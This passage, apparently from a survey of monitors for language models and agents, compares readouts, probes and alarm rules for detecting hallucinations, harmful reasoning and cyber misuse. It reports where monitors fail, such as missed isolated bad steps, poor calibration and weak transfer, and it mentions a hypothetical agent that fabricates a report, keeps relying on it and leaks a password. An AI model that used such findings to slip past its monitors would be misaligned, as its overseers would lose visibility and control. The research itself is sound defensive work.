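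Whole runs may not be independent either. The 200 runs form 100 pairs, and the two runs in each pair share the same timetable of events. In 19 of the pairs, one run is in the training set and the other is in the test set. Researchers should keep such pairs together when they split the data and when they resample it.

### A minimal protocol

1. Split the data by trajectory, and keep trajectories built from the same task or template on the same side. Match bad and harmless cases for length, and vary where the bad step falls.
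2. Run the language model once on the intact transcripts and store the activations. Train one baseline on length alone. For localisation, add a baseline that uses only the step number.
3. Give the readout the same stored inputs in several orders. If its design makes a change impossible, as with a mean or a maximum, skip the test-time shuffle.
4. Shuffle whole steps at test time, leaving the tokens inside each step in order and any padding in place. If the monitor uses windows, cut them first and shuffle inside them. Use at least 20 random permutations per trajectory, each with its own seed, and report the average AUROC and the spread.
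5. Train the same design on shuffled trajectories, with new permutations in every pass through the data. Also train a set model of similar size. Give the ordered, shuffled and set models equal tuning and at least five random starts each.
6. If the ordered model does best, compare it with the position-weighted average, then shuffle within blocks and move whole blocks to find out which kind of order it uses.
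7. Resample whole trajectories 1,000 times, keeping related ones together. Each time, calculate the difference between the ordered model and the set model on the same trajectories. Report the middle 95% of these differences, both for AUROC and for the detection rate at a false positive rate the operator could accept. If that range includes zero, the experiment has not shown that order helps.

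## Order within one text: hallucinated spans and reasoning traces

Three experiments from 2026 carry out parts of this protocol on single texts, such as an answer to a question or a model's written reasoning. They work with tokens and layers, not with an agent's steps. Only one gives fairly direct evidence that using the order within a text improves detection.

### Hallucinated words come in runs

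A language model hallucinates when it makes something up or contradicts its source, and it often does so for several words in a row. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), Itkin tested whether a detector can use these runs. He used RAGTruth, a collection of 17,790 answers, summaries and data descriptions that six language models wrote from source documents. Its annotations mark the passages that contradict the source or have no support in it. The detector had to label every word (Itkin calls these tokens), and 5.6% of them were hallucinated.

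The detector used no activations. It received 33 numbers per token, which Itkin computed from the text with the help of outside models. Twenty of the numbers describe the text, for example whether the word appears in the source. Seven come from a model that judges whether the source supports the sentence. The other six come from a small language model, TinyLlama, and mostly measure how predictable the word was.

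Itkin compared four detectors, each with one more advantage than the last:

| Detector | What it adds | AUROC | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Scores each token separately | 0.730 | |
| Neural network | Can combine features in more complex ways | 0.765 | 32% |
| BiGRU, shuffled tokens | Can use the other tokens of the text | 0.791 | 24% |
| BiGRU, original order | Can use their order | 0.840 | 44% |

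A BiGRU is a pair of GRUs, one reading the text forwards and the other backwards. Itkin's BiGRU had about as many parameters as the neural network it was compared with, so size doesn't explain its advantage. In the shuffled version, Itkin trained and tested the BiGRU on texts with their tokens shuffled, and each token kept its own features and label.

The 44% is a rough figure that could be too high or too low. The features include each token's position in the text, so the shuffled network could in principle recover some of the order. Twelve features also summarise earlier or nearby tokens, such as how many recent words are absent from the source, so even the logistic regression benefits from some order. Both facts make order look less useful than it is. But Itkin did not compare the shuffled network with a set model, which might have scored above 0.791, so the results may also overstate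 how useful order is.

The gap of 0.049 is still large compared with the variation across ten training runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.007 for the ordered network. All the runs used the same test texts, so this standard deviation doesn't include variation from the choice of test texts.

### Why a doubtful word benefits from its neighbours

Itkin explains the gain by treating the labels as a Markov chain, a sequence in which each label depends only on the one before. In RAGTruth, a token is hallucinated with probability 0.902 if the previous token was, and with probability 0.006 if it was not. If b is the probability that the current token is hallucinated, the probability for the next one, before the detector has used its features, is

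b′ = 0.902 b + 0.006 (1 − b) = 0.006 + 0.896 b

Suppose a token's own features are completely ambiguous. Without information about its neighbours, the best estimate of the probability that it is hallucinated is the base rate, about 6%. The estimate rises to 99.9% if both neighbours are certain to be hallucinated and falls to 0.06% if both are certain to be faithful. Itkin calculates that knowing the previous token's label removes 76% of the uncertainty about the current token's label, and knowing both neighbours' labels removes 91%. A real detector has only noisy evidence about those labels, so it will gain less than these percentages suggest.

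The mechanism works only if some tokens are easier to judge than others. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found such a difference in RAGTruth texts by four open models. Each model's uncertainty about its next token separated the first token of a hallucinated span from faithful tokens with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, although the result varied a lot between answers. For later tokens of the span, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. A likely reason is that a model's uncertainty is high before it starts an invented name and low while it completes the name.

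If a detector gives that first token an 80% chance of being hallucinated and gets no information from the tokens that follow, the formula puts the chance at 72% for the next token, 49% for the fifth token after it and 31% for the tenth. The correlation between the labels of two tokens k places apart is 0.896ᵏ, which is about a third at ten tokens and a ninth at twenty.

If order matters only over such short distances, a detector with a short window should capture most of the benefit. Itkin tested a small convolutional network, which combines each token with a limited number of neighbours. It scored 0.813, three quarters of the way from the logistic regression's score to the BiGRU's. With longer training, it reached 0.833 and the BiGRU reached 0.843. In an agent's run with steps of 500 tokens, a dependence this short would fade well before a single step ended. The experiment is therefore evidence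 that word order matters within a step, but it provides very little evidence about the order of steps.

### Closeness more than direction

Persistence is the same in both directions. Spans end as often as they begin, so Itkin's chain has the same transition probabilities read backwards. Judging by the labels alone, a confident score on one token should be as informative about the tokens before it as about those after it. A detector can therefore exploit persistence by using which tokens are close together, without using their order.

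The results fit this fairly well. A GRU that read only forwards had an AUROC of 0.802, one that read only backwards had 0.817, and the two together had 0.840. Several of Itkin's features already summarise the preceding tokens, which makes a forward pass partly redundant. This may explain why the forward network did not do better than the backward one, as we might expect from Snel and Oh's finding that the clearest evidence comes at the start of a span. Itkin's measure of uncertainty was weak, with an AUROC of 0.551 on its own, because it came from TinyLlama and not from the model that wrote the text.

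A monitor that acts while a model is writing can only read forwards, and the forward network scored 0.802, just 0.011 above the shuffled BiGRU. The comparison slightly favours the shuffled network, which had the whole text, including tokens that a live monitor would not have yet. Still, much of the benefit of order in this experiment came from later words.

Borrowing evidence from neighbours also blurs the edges of a span. The BiGRU's average score was already 0.45 just before a hallucinated span began, and it rose gradually to 0.65 by the twentieth token. Itkin also measured how often each detector found the start of a span to within three tokens:

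| Detector | Starts it found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 52% | 10% |
| Convolutional network | 52% | 15% |
| BiGRU | 30% | 17% |

The BiGRU had the best AUROC for token labels but missed the most beginnings of hallucinated spans. An operator who wants to stop a model at its first false statement might prefer the convolutional network.

Neighbouring tokens matter less if the operator only wants to know whether an answer contains a hallucination, because one confidently detected token is enough to flag the answer. For that task, *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) uses a readout that ignores token order.

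### The same comparison with activations

Itkin also tried activations from the models that had written the texts, and attention ratios from another model, Qwen3-14B, which summarise where the model's attention goes at each token. The BiGRU again did better than a linear classifier that scored each token separately:

| Input | Texts by | Linear, per token | BiGRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Llama-2-7B | 0.543 | 0.637 |
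| Activations | Mistral-7B | 0.574 | 0.631 |
| Attention ratios | Four open models | 0.726 | 0.838 |

Itkin reports no shuffled version of these comparisons. The gains may come from order, but they may also come from a more flexible network or from access to the rest of the text. With text features, these last two factors together accounted for more than half the gain.

The activation results are also surprisingly poor. Itkin's conclusion that a model's internal states do not reliably reflect whether it is hallucinating seems too strong, since Lu and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.878 using activations to judge single sentences of reasoning. Lu and colleagues used different texts and labels, but Itkin's own results also suggest a problem with training. Adding the activations to the 33 text features lowered the BiGRU's AUROC on Mistral's texts from 0.833 to 0.793. A network with enough data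 can learn to ignore useless inputs, so the drop suggests that the BiGRU overfitted the 16,384 extra numbers per token.

### Order over time or knowledge of the layer?

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, did compare an ordered model with a set model, and both used activations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a question with a candidate answer and trained a classifier to judge from the model's internal states whether the answer was correct. The classifier's inputs were the changes from one layer to the next:

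d(t, l) = h(t, l+1) − h(t, l)

They arranged these vectors in one sequence, first all the layers of the first token from bottom to top, then those of the second token, and so on. A text of 100 tokens gives about 3,200 vectors. An LSTM processed them in this order. The set model, called Set MLP, applied the same small network to every vector, averaged the results and classified the average.

The researchers trained each classifier on one dataset of questions and tested it on that dataset and eight others. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, with a linear probe on the last token's middle-layer activation for comparison.

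| Training set | Tested on | LSTM | Set MLP | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Same dataset | 82.2 | 68.7 | 75.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | Eight others | 79.3 | 73.2 | 70.5 |
| ARC-Easy | Same dataset | 89.1 | 89.9 | 84.0 |
| ARC-Easy | Eight others | 76.3 | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| OpenBookQA | Same dataset | 90.8 | 89.0 | 83.2 |
| OpenBookQA | Eight others | 76.8 | 72.7 | 65.1 |

When tested on the dataset used for training, the LSTM had a large advantage over the Set MLP only on ARC-Challenge, where the Set MLP did worse than the linear probe and may have trained badly. On datasets not used for training, the LSTM beat the Set MLP every time, by 3.6 to 6.1 percentage points. Damirchi and colleagues conclude that the order of the updates matters, as well as which updates occurred.

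But their sequence combines the order of tokens with the order of layers. The LSTM receives the layers in the same cycle for every token, so it can learn which layer each vector came from and treat early and late layers differently. The Set MLP receives no layer number and applies the same function to every vector. It may learn to recognise some layers, but only from the vectors themselves. The LSTM could therefore outperform the Set MLP even if token order were irrelevant.

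Another of their tests helps to separate the two. They restricted the LSTM either to one layer across all tokens, which leaves only the order of the text, or to the last token across all layers, which leaves only the order of the layers. Accuracy on the eight other datasets was as follows:

| Input to the LSTM | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, all tokens | 70.4 | 70.8 |
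| All layers, last token | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| All layers, all tokens | 79.3 | 76.3 |

With a single layer, reading the tokens in order was no better than the linear probe on one token. On ARC-Easy, the LSTM beat the Set MLP, which had every token, by 3.6 points. The last token alone beat it by 3.3 points, so nearly all of the LSTM's advantage appears without reading the tokens in order. The last token's activations do reflect the earlier text, but the language model put that information there, not the LSTM.

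For ARC-Challenge, adding the other tokens raised accuracy by 5.6 points, so their order could have a larger effect here. But the gain could equally come from having more vectors to average. One result also inflates the LSTM's score. The LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge reached 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, while an LSTM trained on BoolQ itself reached only 85.1%. Damirchi and colleagues do not give the Set MLP's score on BoolQ. If it was about 55%, like the linear probe's, BoolQ alone would account for 5.2 of the 6.1 points between the LSTM and the Set MLP.

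A set model that knows the layers would settle the question. It could join all the layer changes of a token into one long vector, apply a network φ to each token's vector, average over the tokens and apply a second network ρ:

score = ρ( mean over t of φ(d(t, 1), …, d(t, L)) )

This model can use the full path through the layers but ignores the order of the tokens. If it matched the LSTM, the advantage would not come from token order. Until someone runs that comparison, *Truth as a Trajectory* is better evidence for using several layers than for using token order.

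### Curves of probe scores

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied seven models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, that write out their reasoning before they answer. The paper trained and tested probes that use the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the final answer will be harmful.

They first compared ways of pooling the tokens. On the WildGuardMix test set, maximum pooling had an average AUROC of 0.925, mean pooling 0.913 and the last token 0.720. The two methods that ignore token order thus did far better than the one that depends on which token comes last. Scores for single tokens were very noisy, changing by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. The small difference between maximum and mean is weak evidence about pooling, because the researchers used a different type of probe for each.

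An earlier conference abstract of the same work reported that mean pooling did barely better than chance. The revised paper traces this to a rounding error. The probe subtracts two numbers in the thousands that differ by around 1, and the researchers had stored them in a format that can represent only every eighth or sixteenth whole number at that size. With a more precise format, mean pooling no longer did poorly.

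The researchers then computed a score after every token, which gives a curve that they call a probe trajectory. For a single layer, with φ as a small network that processes each token's activation, the curve is

u(t) = max over i ≤ t of φ(h(i))

p(t) = σ(w · u(t) + b)

The maximum applies separately to each number in the vector. Some of the weights w are negative, so the curve can fall as well as rise. Its last point is the ordinary maximum-pooled score, which the paper calls the static probe.

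A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then received 55 features of this curve. If we hold the curve fixed and rearrange its points within the prompt and within the reasoning, the main features fall into two groups:

| Unaffected by the order of the points | Affected by it |
|---|---|
| Mean, median, maximum, root mean square | Last value, and its distance from the maximum |
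| Variance, interquartile range | Slopes, curvature, largest fall and recovery |
| Share of points above 0.8, above 0.7 or below 0.2 | Longest run above 0.7 or 0.9, first point above 0.8 |
| Ratios of reasoning to prompt (mean and maximum) | Jump from prompt to reasoning, mean of each third |
| | Number of peaks, position of the highest point, autocorrelation |

The classification of features changes if we shuffle the activations and recompute the curve. The score sequences A = (0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1) and B = (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8) contain the same scores in different orders. Their running maxima are (0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9), with means of 0.70 and 0.90, so the mean of the curve depends on when the high scores arrived. The last value is the maximum of all the scores, so it doesn't depend on the order of the activations, although it does depend on the order of the curve's points.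 A test that shuffled only the finished curve would therefore classify both features wrongly.

### Where the curves help

Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared the random forest with the static probe in 112 combinations of model, training set and test set. The improvement was large where the static probe was weak:

| AUROC of the static probe | Combinations | Average gain | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
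| Below 0.70 | 34 | 0.217 | 0 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 29 | 0.068 | 0 |
| 0.80 or above | 49 | 0.000 | 14 |

The average over all 112 is about 0.08. Some of the weak probes were worse than random, so they were easy to improve on. On Aegis, another safety dataset, the static probes for the two Gemma models had AUROCs of 0.307 and 0.462, and the random forest raised these to 0.802 and 0.835. The resulting monitors are useful, but their gains over chance (an AUROC of 0.5) are 0.30 and 0.34, smaller than the gains of 0.49 and 0.37 over the static probes.

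The random forest also had an advantage unrelated to order. The researchers trained the static probe on example conversations with the original datasets' labels, but they trained the random forest on labels of what each model did. The random forest therefore had extra training on what the test measures. Such training can improve results substantially. With the same features and probe, training the random forest on Aegis instead of WildGuardMix raised its AUROC on Aegis by 0.03 to 0.13, depending on the model.

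None of the ablations isolates order. The researchers varied how many of six feature groups the classifier received, but every group contains order-sensitive features. For harmful answers, the most influential features describe where the curve ends up, including its last value, which is the static score. A standard library of 22 time-series features worked about as well as the 55 hand-made ones, so the gain does not depend on the exact list. A convolutional network trained on the curves significantly improved on the static probe for two of four models on Aegis. Its filters can respond to order, but it could also have learned something close to a mean or a maximum.

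A direct test would be to train a random forest on the same labels, using only statistics that ignore the order of the separate token scores and leaving out the running maximum. If this forest matched the full classifier, the benefit would come from richer statistics and better labels.

The advantage is also less clear at the low false positive rates an operator needs. Chrabąszcz and colleagues looked at 508 harmful answers that followed harmless-looking reasoning. With thresholds that flagged 5% of safe answers, the static probe detected 38% of the harmful answers and the random forest detected 42%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

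### Wrong answers in mathematics

The same researchers applied the method to wrong answers in mathematics. They trained the random forest on six topics from MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested it on the seventh. It beat the static probe by 0.063 on average. In transfer between MATH and GSM8K, a set of school problems, the curves gave no improvement for five of the seven models. For the two Gemma models, they gave improvements of 0.24 and 0.57 on GSM8K, where those models' static probes were weakest.

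Across models, the gain on GSM8K had a correlation of −0.93 with the static probe's AUROC. This correlation is less informative than it looks, because the gain is the new AUROC minus the static probe's. If the new AUROC varies little between models, the correlation will be strongly negative by arithmetic alone.

The influential features for mathematics, such as how often the curve crosses its own mean, depend on the order of the curve's points. But the classifier did not need a long stretch of reasoning. Its average AUROC was 0.857 with the first 5% of each text and 0.842 with the full text, so any order it used must have been local or early.

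Text length may also have helped the classifier. For half of the texts, 5% is 40 tokens or fewer, yet a fixed limit of 50 tokens gave an AUROC of only 0.777. Chrabąszcz and colleagues suggest that most of the evidence is in long texts, where 5% is more than 50 tokens. They also removed the token count from the features, but the number of peaks and the slope per token can still reflect the excerpt's length, and the length of a 5% excerpt reveals the length of the whole text. If wrong answers follow longer reasoning, the classifier could use this information, which is unavailable in live monitoring because the 5% point can't be identified until the text is complete.

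### How persistent a label has to be

Itkin's Markov chain suggests why order helped with hallucinated tokens and why there is less reason to expect it to help in the other two experiments. Define the persistence of a label as

λ = P(bad | previous bad) − P(bad | previous harmless)

If λ is 0, the labels are independent and a token's neighbours contain no information about its label. If λ is 1, the label never changes within a text, and every token is evidence about the same thing. Suppose also that, given the label, the evidence xᵢ from different tokens is independent. Then the logarithm of the odds that the text is bad is

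log odds = log prior odds + Σ log [ P(xᵢ | bad) / P(xᵢ | harmless) ]

This is a sum, so token order adds nothing in that case, although pooling many tokens helps a great deal. Order is useful at intermediate values of λ, where nearby tokens probably share a label but distant ones may not. RAGTruth has a λ of 0.896, and its hallucinated runs last about ten tokens on average in texts that are typically 60 to 200 tokens long.

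*Truth as a Trajectory* and *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* give each text a single label, for whether a candidate is correct in the first and whether the final answer is harmful in the second. This is consistent with pooling over tokens working much better than reading only the last token. A label that applies to the whole text is not by itself a reason to expect order to help. Order could still help if the evidence changes as the text goes on, for example if early tokens are less reliable or if one token changes the meaning of another.

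For agents, the relevant λ is between steps. Researchers can estimate it by labelling every step and counting how often a bad step follows another. If an agent leaks a password in one step and then returns to ordinary work, λ is close to 0 and the neighbouring steps give little evidence of which step was bad. A cover-up may last longer. In the invented run, the agent fabricates the report at step 5 and relies on it at step 6, and any later step that used the file would be dishonest too. When a label switches on and stays on like this, a bad step makes later steps suspect but not earlier ones, whereas in a hallucinated span it makes both suspect.

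A simple baseline can measure how much of an improvement comes from persistence. It updates a pointwise probe's scores with the two transition probabilities, as in the formula for b′. If a recurrent monitor does no better than this baseline, it has probably learned only that bad steps tend to follow one another. In one of Itkin's runs, adding an explicit model of label transitions to the BiGRU left its AUROC unchanged at 0.845, presumably because the network had already learned how long hallucinations last.

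## Locating harm in long agent sessions and raising one alarm

Order helps find hallucinated words because they come in short runs. An agent's trajectory is much longer, and an operator needs to locate the harm and decide whether to intervene. Alfano and colleagues compared six readouts on both tasks while developing the Iris Cyber Probe, the minGRU monitor for cyber misuse. They trained on 52,387 trajectories and tested on another 6,282, of which 2,828 contained something harmful.

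A language model split each trajectory into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, then labelled each chunk based on that chunk and everything before it. The training set has over a million labelled chunks, and the test set has 25,004 harmful and 91,585 harmless ones. Every readout scores each token. A chunk's score is the highest token score in it, and a trajectory's score is the highest score in the trajectory, adjusted because user requests and the agent's own work have separate thresholds.

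### Six readouts on the same trajectories

The main measure covers only false positive rates up to 10%. If A is the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate in that range, then

pAUROC = ½ (1 + (A − 0.005) / (0.1 − 0.005))

so chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1. A value of 0.884 corresponds to an average detection rate of 78% over that range, and 0.786 to 59%. The last two columns of the table use thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless trajectories in the validation data.

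| Readout | Chunks (pAUROC) | Trajectories (pAUROC) | Harmful chunks detected | Harmful trajectories detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minGRU | 0.884 | 0.950 | 65.0% | 80.2% |
| State-space model (Mamba-2) | 0.878 | 0.947 | 67.5% | 81.5% |
| Local attention with minGRU memory | 0.875 | 0.949 | 69.3% | 81.7% |
| Global causal attention | 0.871 | 0.951 | 57.3% | 77.3% |
| Per-token network | 0.835 | 0.939 | 50.3% | 75.7% |
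| Fixed-query attention | 0.786 | 0.930 | 43.4% | 71.0% |

The readouts differ by up to 0.098 on chunks but only 0.021 on trajectories. The per-token network is the most useful baseline here because the maximum it takes ignores the order of the stored activations. It came within 0.012 of the best readout at flagging trajectories, a small difference that is not very certain given standard errors of 0.005 to 0.007.

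At the same false positive rate on harmless trajectories (0.98%), the minGRU's detection rate was 14.7 percentage points higher than the per-token network's on harmful chunks, but only 4.5 points higher on harmful trajectories. The gap shrinks mainly because one detected chunk is enough to flag a whole trajectory. Harmful trajectories in the test set have almost nine harmful chunks on average. If a monitor detected each of nine chunks independently with a probability of one half, it would miss all nine in only 0.2% of cases (0.5⁹). The per-token network detected half the chunks but missed 24% of the trajectories, so its misses must cluster in certain trajectories. Even with this clustering, a single hit makes up for many missed chunks in the same trajectory.

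The chunk measure also counts false alarms on harmless parts of harmful trajectories, which the trajectory measure ignores. With a looser threshold, meant to flag 5% of harmless trajectories, the minGRU flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in harmful trajectories and 0.8% of the chunks in harmless trajectories. Some of these alarms may be correct, since Alfano and colleagues inspected the flagged chunks and many seemed to contain harm that the labelling model had missed.

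Fixed-query attention flagged 16.7% of all harmless chunks at its looser threshold, while the per-token network flagged 8.7%. This is likely because the attention monitor's weighted average covers everything so far and stays high after a harmful request, even if the agent refuses.

An alarm in a late chunk counts as a success for the whole trajectory, although the agent may already have given harmful help before an operator could stop it. At the looser threshold, the minGRU's first alarm came in the first harmful chunk in 56% of harmful trajectories, before it in 10% and after it in 28%. The other 6% had no alarm.

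### Order or access to earlier content?

The minGRU beat the per-token network by 0.049 on chunks, and global attention achieved 0.036 of that gain. The global attention readout has one layer and no positional embeddings, so its output at each token doesn't depend on the order of the tokens before it. A readout could therefore get about three quarters of the gain by using earlier tokens without their order.

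Using information about what has already happened is itself a limited use of order. The remaining 0.013 could come from the order of earlier events, from the minGRU's ability to give recent events more weight, or from chance. The published standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

Fixed-query attention, like global attention, covers the whole past, yet it did worse on chunks than the network that scores each token alone, so access to earlier content was not enough by itself. Global attention also lets the current token determine which earlier tokens matter. This seems to be what helps, although global attention is also a larger model.

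A test on isolated requests supports the idea that the minGRU's advantage comes from using history. On 1,750 single requests about cybersecurity, the minGRU had a pAUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.866 for the per-token network and 0.873 for fixed-query attention. On user requests inside long trajectories, the minGRU scored 0.909 and the per-token network 0.863. The two sets of requests differ in other ways, but if the minGRU were simply better at recognising harmful text, it should have led on both.

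Alfano and colleagues did not train any readout on shuffled input, so their results can't separate the effect of order from the effect of access to earlier content. A direct test would keep each chunk intact, permute the stored activations of everything before it, and retrain the minGRU. If the pAUROC stayed near 0.884, the order of earlier events would add little beyond their content. If it fell towards 0.871 or below, order would be the more likely explanation.

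### Labels and training data

The choice of labels had a larger effect than the choice of readout. Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of minGRUs that differed only in their labels. One of each pair learned from labelled chunks, and the other from a single label per trajectory. They repeated this with three learning rates:

| Training labels | Request chunks | Agent's chunks | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
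| One per chunk | 0.889–0.900 | 0.843–0.863 | 0.939–0.947 |
| One per trajectory | 0.596–0.654 | 0.614–0.624 | 0.950–0.960 |

With trajectory labels, the minGRU was slightly better at flagging trajectories but much worse at locating the harm. This is unsurprising, because training rewards a high score anywhere in a harmful trajectory, including on harmless chunks that share its topic. A recurrent network can also raise its score at the first suspicious sign and keep it high. So an order-sensitive design doesn't guarantee good localisation.

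The benefit of the recurrent design also depended on the amount of data. With 10,000 labelled chunks, from about 500 trajectories, the minGRU and the per-token network performed similarly. The minGRU gained more from additional data and was still improving at a million chunks. An experiment with a few hundred trajectories could therefore miss a benefit from order that a larger one would find.

The minGRU still outperformed the per-token network on data from new sources. Alfano and colleagues trained probes only on synthetic trajectories from their automated attacker and tested them on trajectories from real deployments and outside vendors. The minGRU's pAUROC on chunks fell from 0.937 on new synthetic trajectories to 0.698 on the outside data, and the per-token network's fell from 0.905 to 0.647. The minGRU's lead was 0.032 on the synthetic data and 0.051 on the outside data, but both probes'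 scores dropped by far more than the gap between them.

### How false alarms add up

The simplest policy is to raise an alarm at the first step whose score crosses a fixed threshold, as *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) does. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, this policy flags about 40% of harmless runs. Gao shows that if the steps are not independent, that share can be anywhere from 5%, when the same runs cause the false alarms at every step, to 50%, when no run has more than one false alarm.

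The minGRU's results give a rough idea of how much false alarms cluster in real monitors. At the looser threshold, it flagged 0.8% of the chunks in harmless trajectories. The published totals imply about 13 chunks per harmless trajectory, so if false alarms were independent, about 10% of trajectories of that length would have contained at least one. Only 5.4% did, so false alarms evidently cluster, with about two flagged chunks in each flagged trajectory.

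An operator can account for this without modelling the dependence. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes two ways to set the threshold. The first divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of steps, so a 5% limit over ten steps allows 0.5% per step. This keeps the overall rate within the limit but is stricter than necessary if alarms cluster. The second records the highest score in each harmless calibration trajectory and sets the threshold among those maxima, which already reflect trajectory length and clustering.

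Gao used maxima in the same way in the audit where a monitor with a high AUROC caught none of the 38 bad cases. Each case was ten attempts at one task, not a trajectory of ten steps. The cases came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in tool results, and the agent was based on Qwen2.5-7B.

Gao took the highest score among the harmless attempts in each of 100 calibration cases and set the 5% threshold at the second-highest of these values. With 95% confidence, at most 4.7% of new cases from the same distribution would exceed it. Calibrating a threshold at all requires at least

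m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4

or 59 independent harmless cases. On another benchmark, with web tasks, Gao had only 23, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms.

The AUROC of 0.922 and the lack of detections on AgentDojo are not quite comparable, because the AUROC compares single attempts and the detection count uses the highest score over several attempts. Gao's main monitor, which used the last token's activation instead of the mean, had an AUROC of 0.803 on whole cases and caught two of the 38.

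The calibration also failed to hold on the test cases. The main monitor's threshold was set for a 10% false alarm rate, but the monitor flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, there would be only a 0.17% chance of a result that high.

Gao had planned for at least 40 positive cases and describes the support as insufficient. Activation monitors did better elsewhere in the audit, where they detected 64% of high-stakes inputs and 72% of future refusals at the 5% threshold when combined with text features. The audit therefore doesn't show that activations are useless for alarms.

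### Requiring a second alarm

Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for a second one. For ten independent steps with a 5% false alarm rate each, the chances of flagging a harmless run are:

- Any alarm: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%
- Two alarms anywhere: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 8.6%
- Two alarms in a row: 1 − a₁₀ = 2.1%

Here aₙ is the chance that n steps contain no two neighbouring alarms. Such a sequence ends either in a quiet step or in a quiet step followed by an alarm, which gives

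aₙ = 0.95 aₙ₋₁ + 0.05 × 0.95 aₙ₋₂, with a₀ = a₁ = 1

Of the three rules, only "two in a row" uses order, and only to check which alarms are adjacent. The comparison in which it seems best by far leaves out how much real harm each rule would miss. A fair comparison would set every rule to the same false alarm rate over the whole run.

Suppose that harmless steps have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that bad steps score 2 higher on average, and that the scores are independent. If we set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless ten-step runs, the detection rates are as follows:

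| Rule | Harmless steps above the threshold | One bad step (5) | Two neighbours (5 and 6) | Two far apart (3 and 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 0.5% | 32% | 51% | 51% |
| Two anywhere | 3.7% | 18% | 47% | 47% |
| Two in a row | 7.8% | 14% | 56% | 21% |

Because the "two in a row" rule rarely fires by accident, it can use a much lower threshold for each step. This gives it a small advantage when the bad steps are next to each other, but it does much worse when they are far apart, and worst when there is only one. For example, it would often miss an agent that posts a password in one step and then returns to ordinary work. The rule also loses some of its advantage if false alarms cluster, as the minGRU's seem to, because two in a row are then more common than the calculation assumes.

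*Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026), an engineering study of networks with feedback, shows the same trade-off. Raising the threshold and requiring more consecutive alarms reduced the share of harmless runs flagged from 90% to 10%. But the strictest setting missed 18 of 40 real changes, while the loosest missed none.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) presents an activation probe meant to reduce false alarms from single technical words in harmless conversations about biology and chemistry. During training, the probe averages the scores within each 16-token window, then averages the eight highest window scores. At a false positive rate of 1%, this raised the detection rate by 36% compared with earlier streaming probes. The eight windows can be anywhere in the text, so the method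 is closer to requiring several alarms anywhere than to requiring several in a row.

But it may not always require separate pieces of evidence. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one extreme token can raise the scores of eight windows at once.

He and colleagues also tested a training penalty on uneven evidence within a text. The penalty usually helped a little when applied only to harmless texts, but it could hurt when applied to harmful texts as well, especially with Google's windowed attention readout on the model Gemma 2. In that case, an AUROC variant that emphasises low false positive rates fell from 72.4% to 67.9%. They suggest that real harm can be scattered, for instance when a user makes a harmful request and returns to it later, so training shouldn't penalise uneven evidence in harmful texts.

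### Accumulating evidence with a cumulative sum

A rule that counts alarms treats a score just above the threshold the same as a very high one, and ignores a score just below it. The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence instead:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ), where zₜ = log [ p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ) ]

Here xₜ is the observation at step t, p₁ is its probability if the behaviour has turned bad, and p₀ is its probability if it has not. The evidence zₜ is positive when the observation is more typical of bad behaviour. The monitor raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a threshold.

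The reset to zero makes the detector sensitive to order. For example, the sequences A = (0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1) and B = (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8) contain the same scores in different orders. If we use the score minus 0.5 as a simple substitute for zₜ, both totals end at −0.1 without the reset. With the reset, the running sum is 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3 for A and 0.4, 0, 0, 0.3 for B. A threshold of 0.6 would flag only A, where the high scores are adjacent.

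Reversing the steps of a trajectory still doesn't change the highest value its CUSUM reaches. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that Sₜ equals the largest sum of evidence over any unbroken stretch of steps ending at step t. The highest value in a trajectory is therefore the largest sum over any unbroken stretch, which is the same in either direction. Like the maximum of a rolling mean, it depends on which steps are close together but not on which came first, though the length of the stretch can adapt to the data.

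If p₀ is correct, a running total that starts at zero and never resets has at most a 5% chance of reaching log 20, or about 3, on harmless data, however long the session lasts. This follows from a general result in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026). But a long harmless stretch would push the total far below zero, and it would have to climb back up before later harm could raise an alarm. The CUSUM avoids this problem by resetting, but it loses the guarantee, so an operator has to calibrate it for sessions of a given length.

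Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, used the CUSUM to study how soon a detector can react to a hallucination. If an average hallucinated token supplies D units of evidence and the operator accepts one false alarm per γ faithful tokens, the shortest possible average delay for large γ is approximately

delay ≥ ln γ / D

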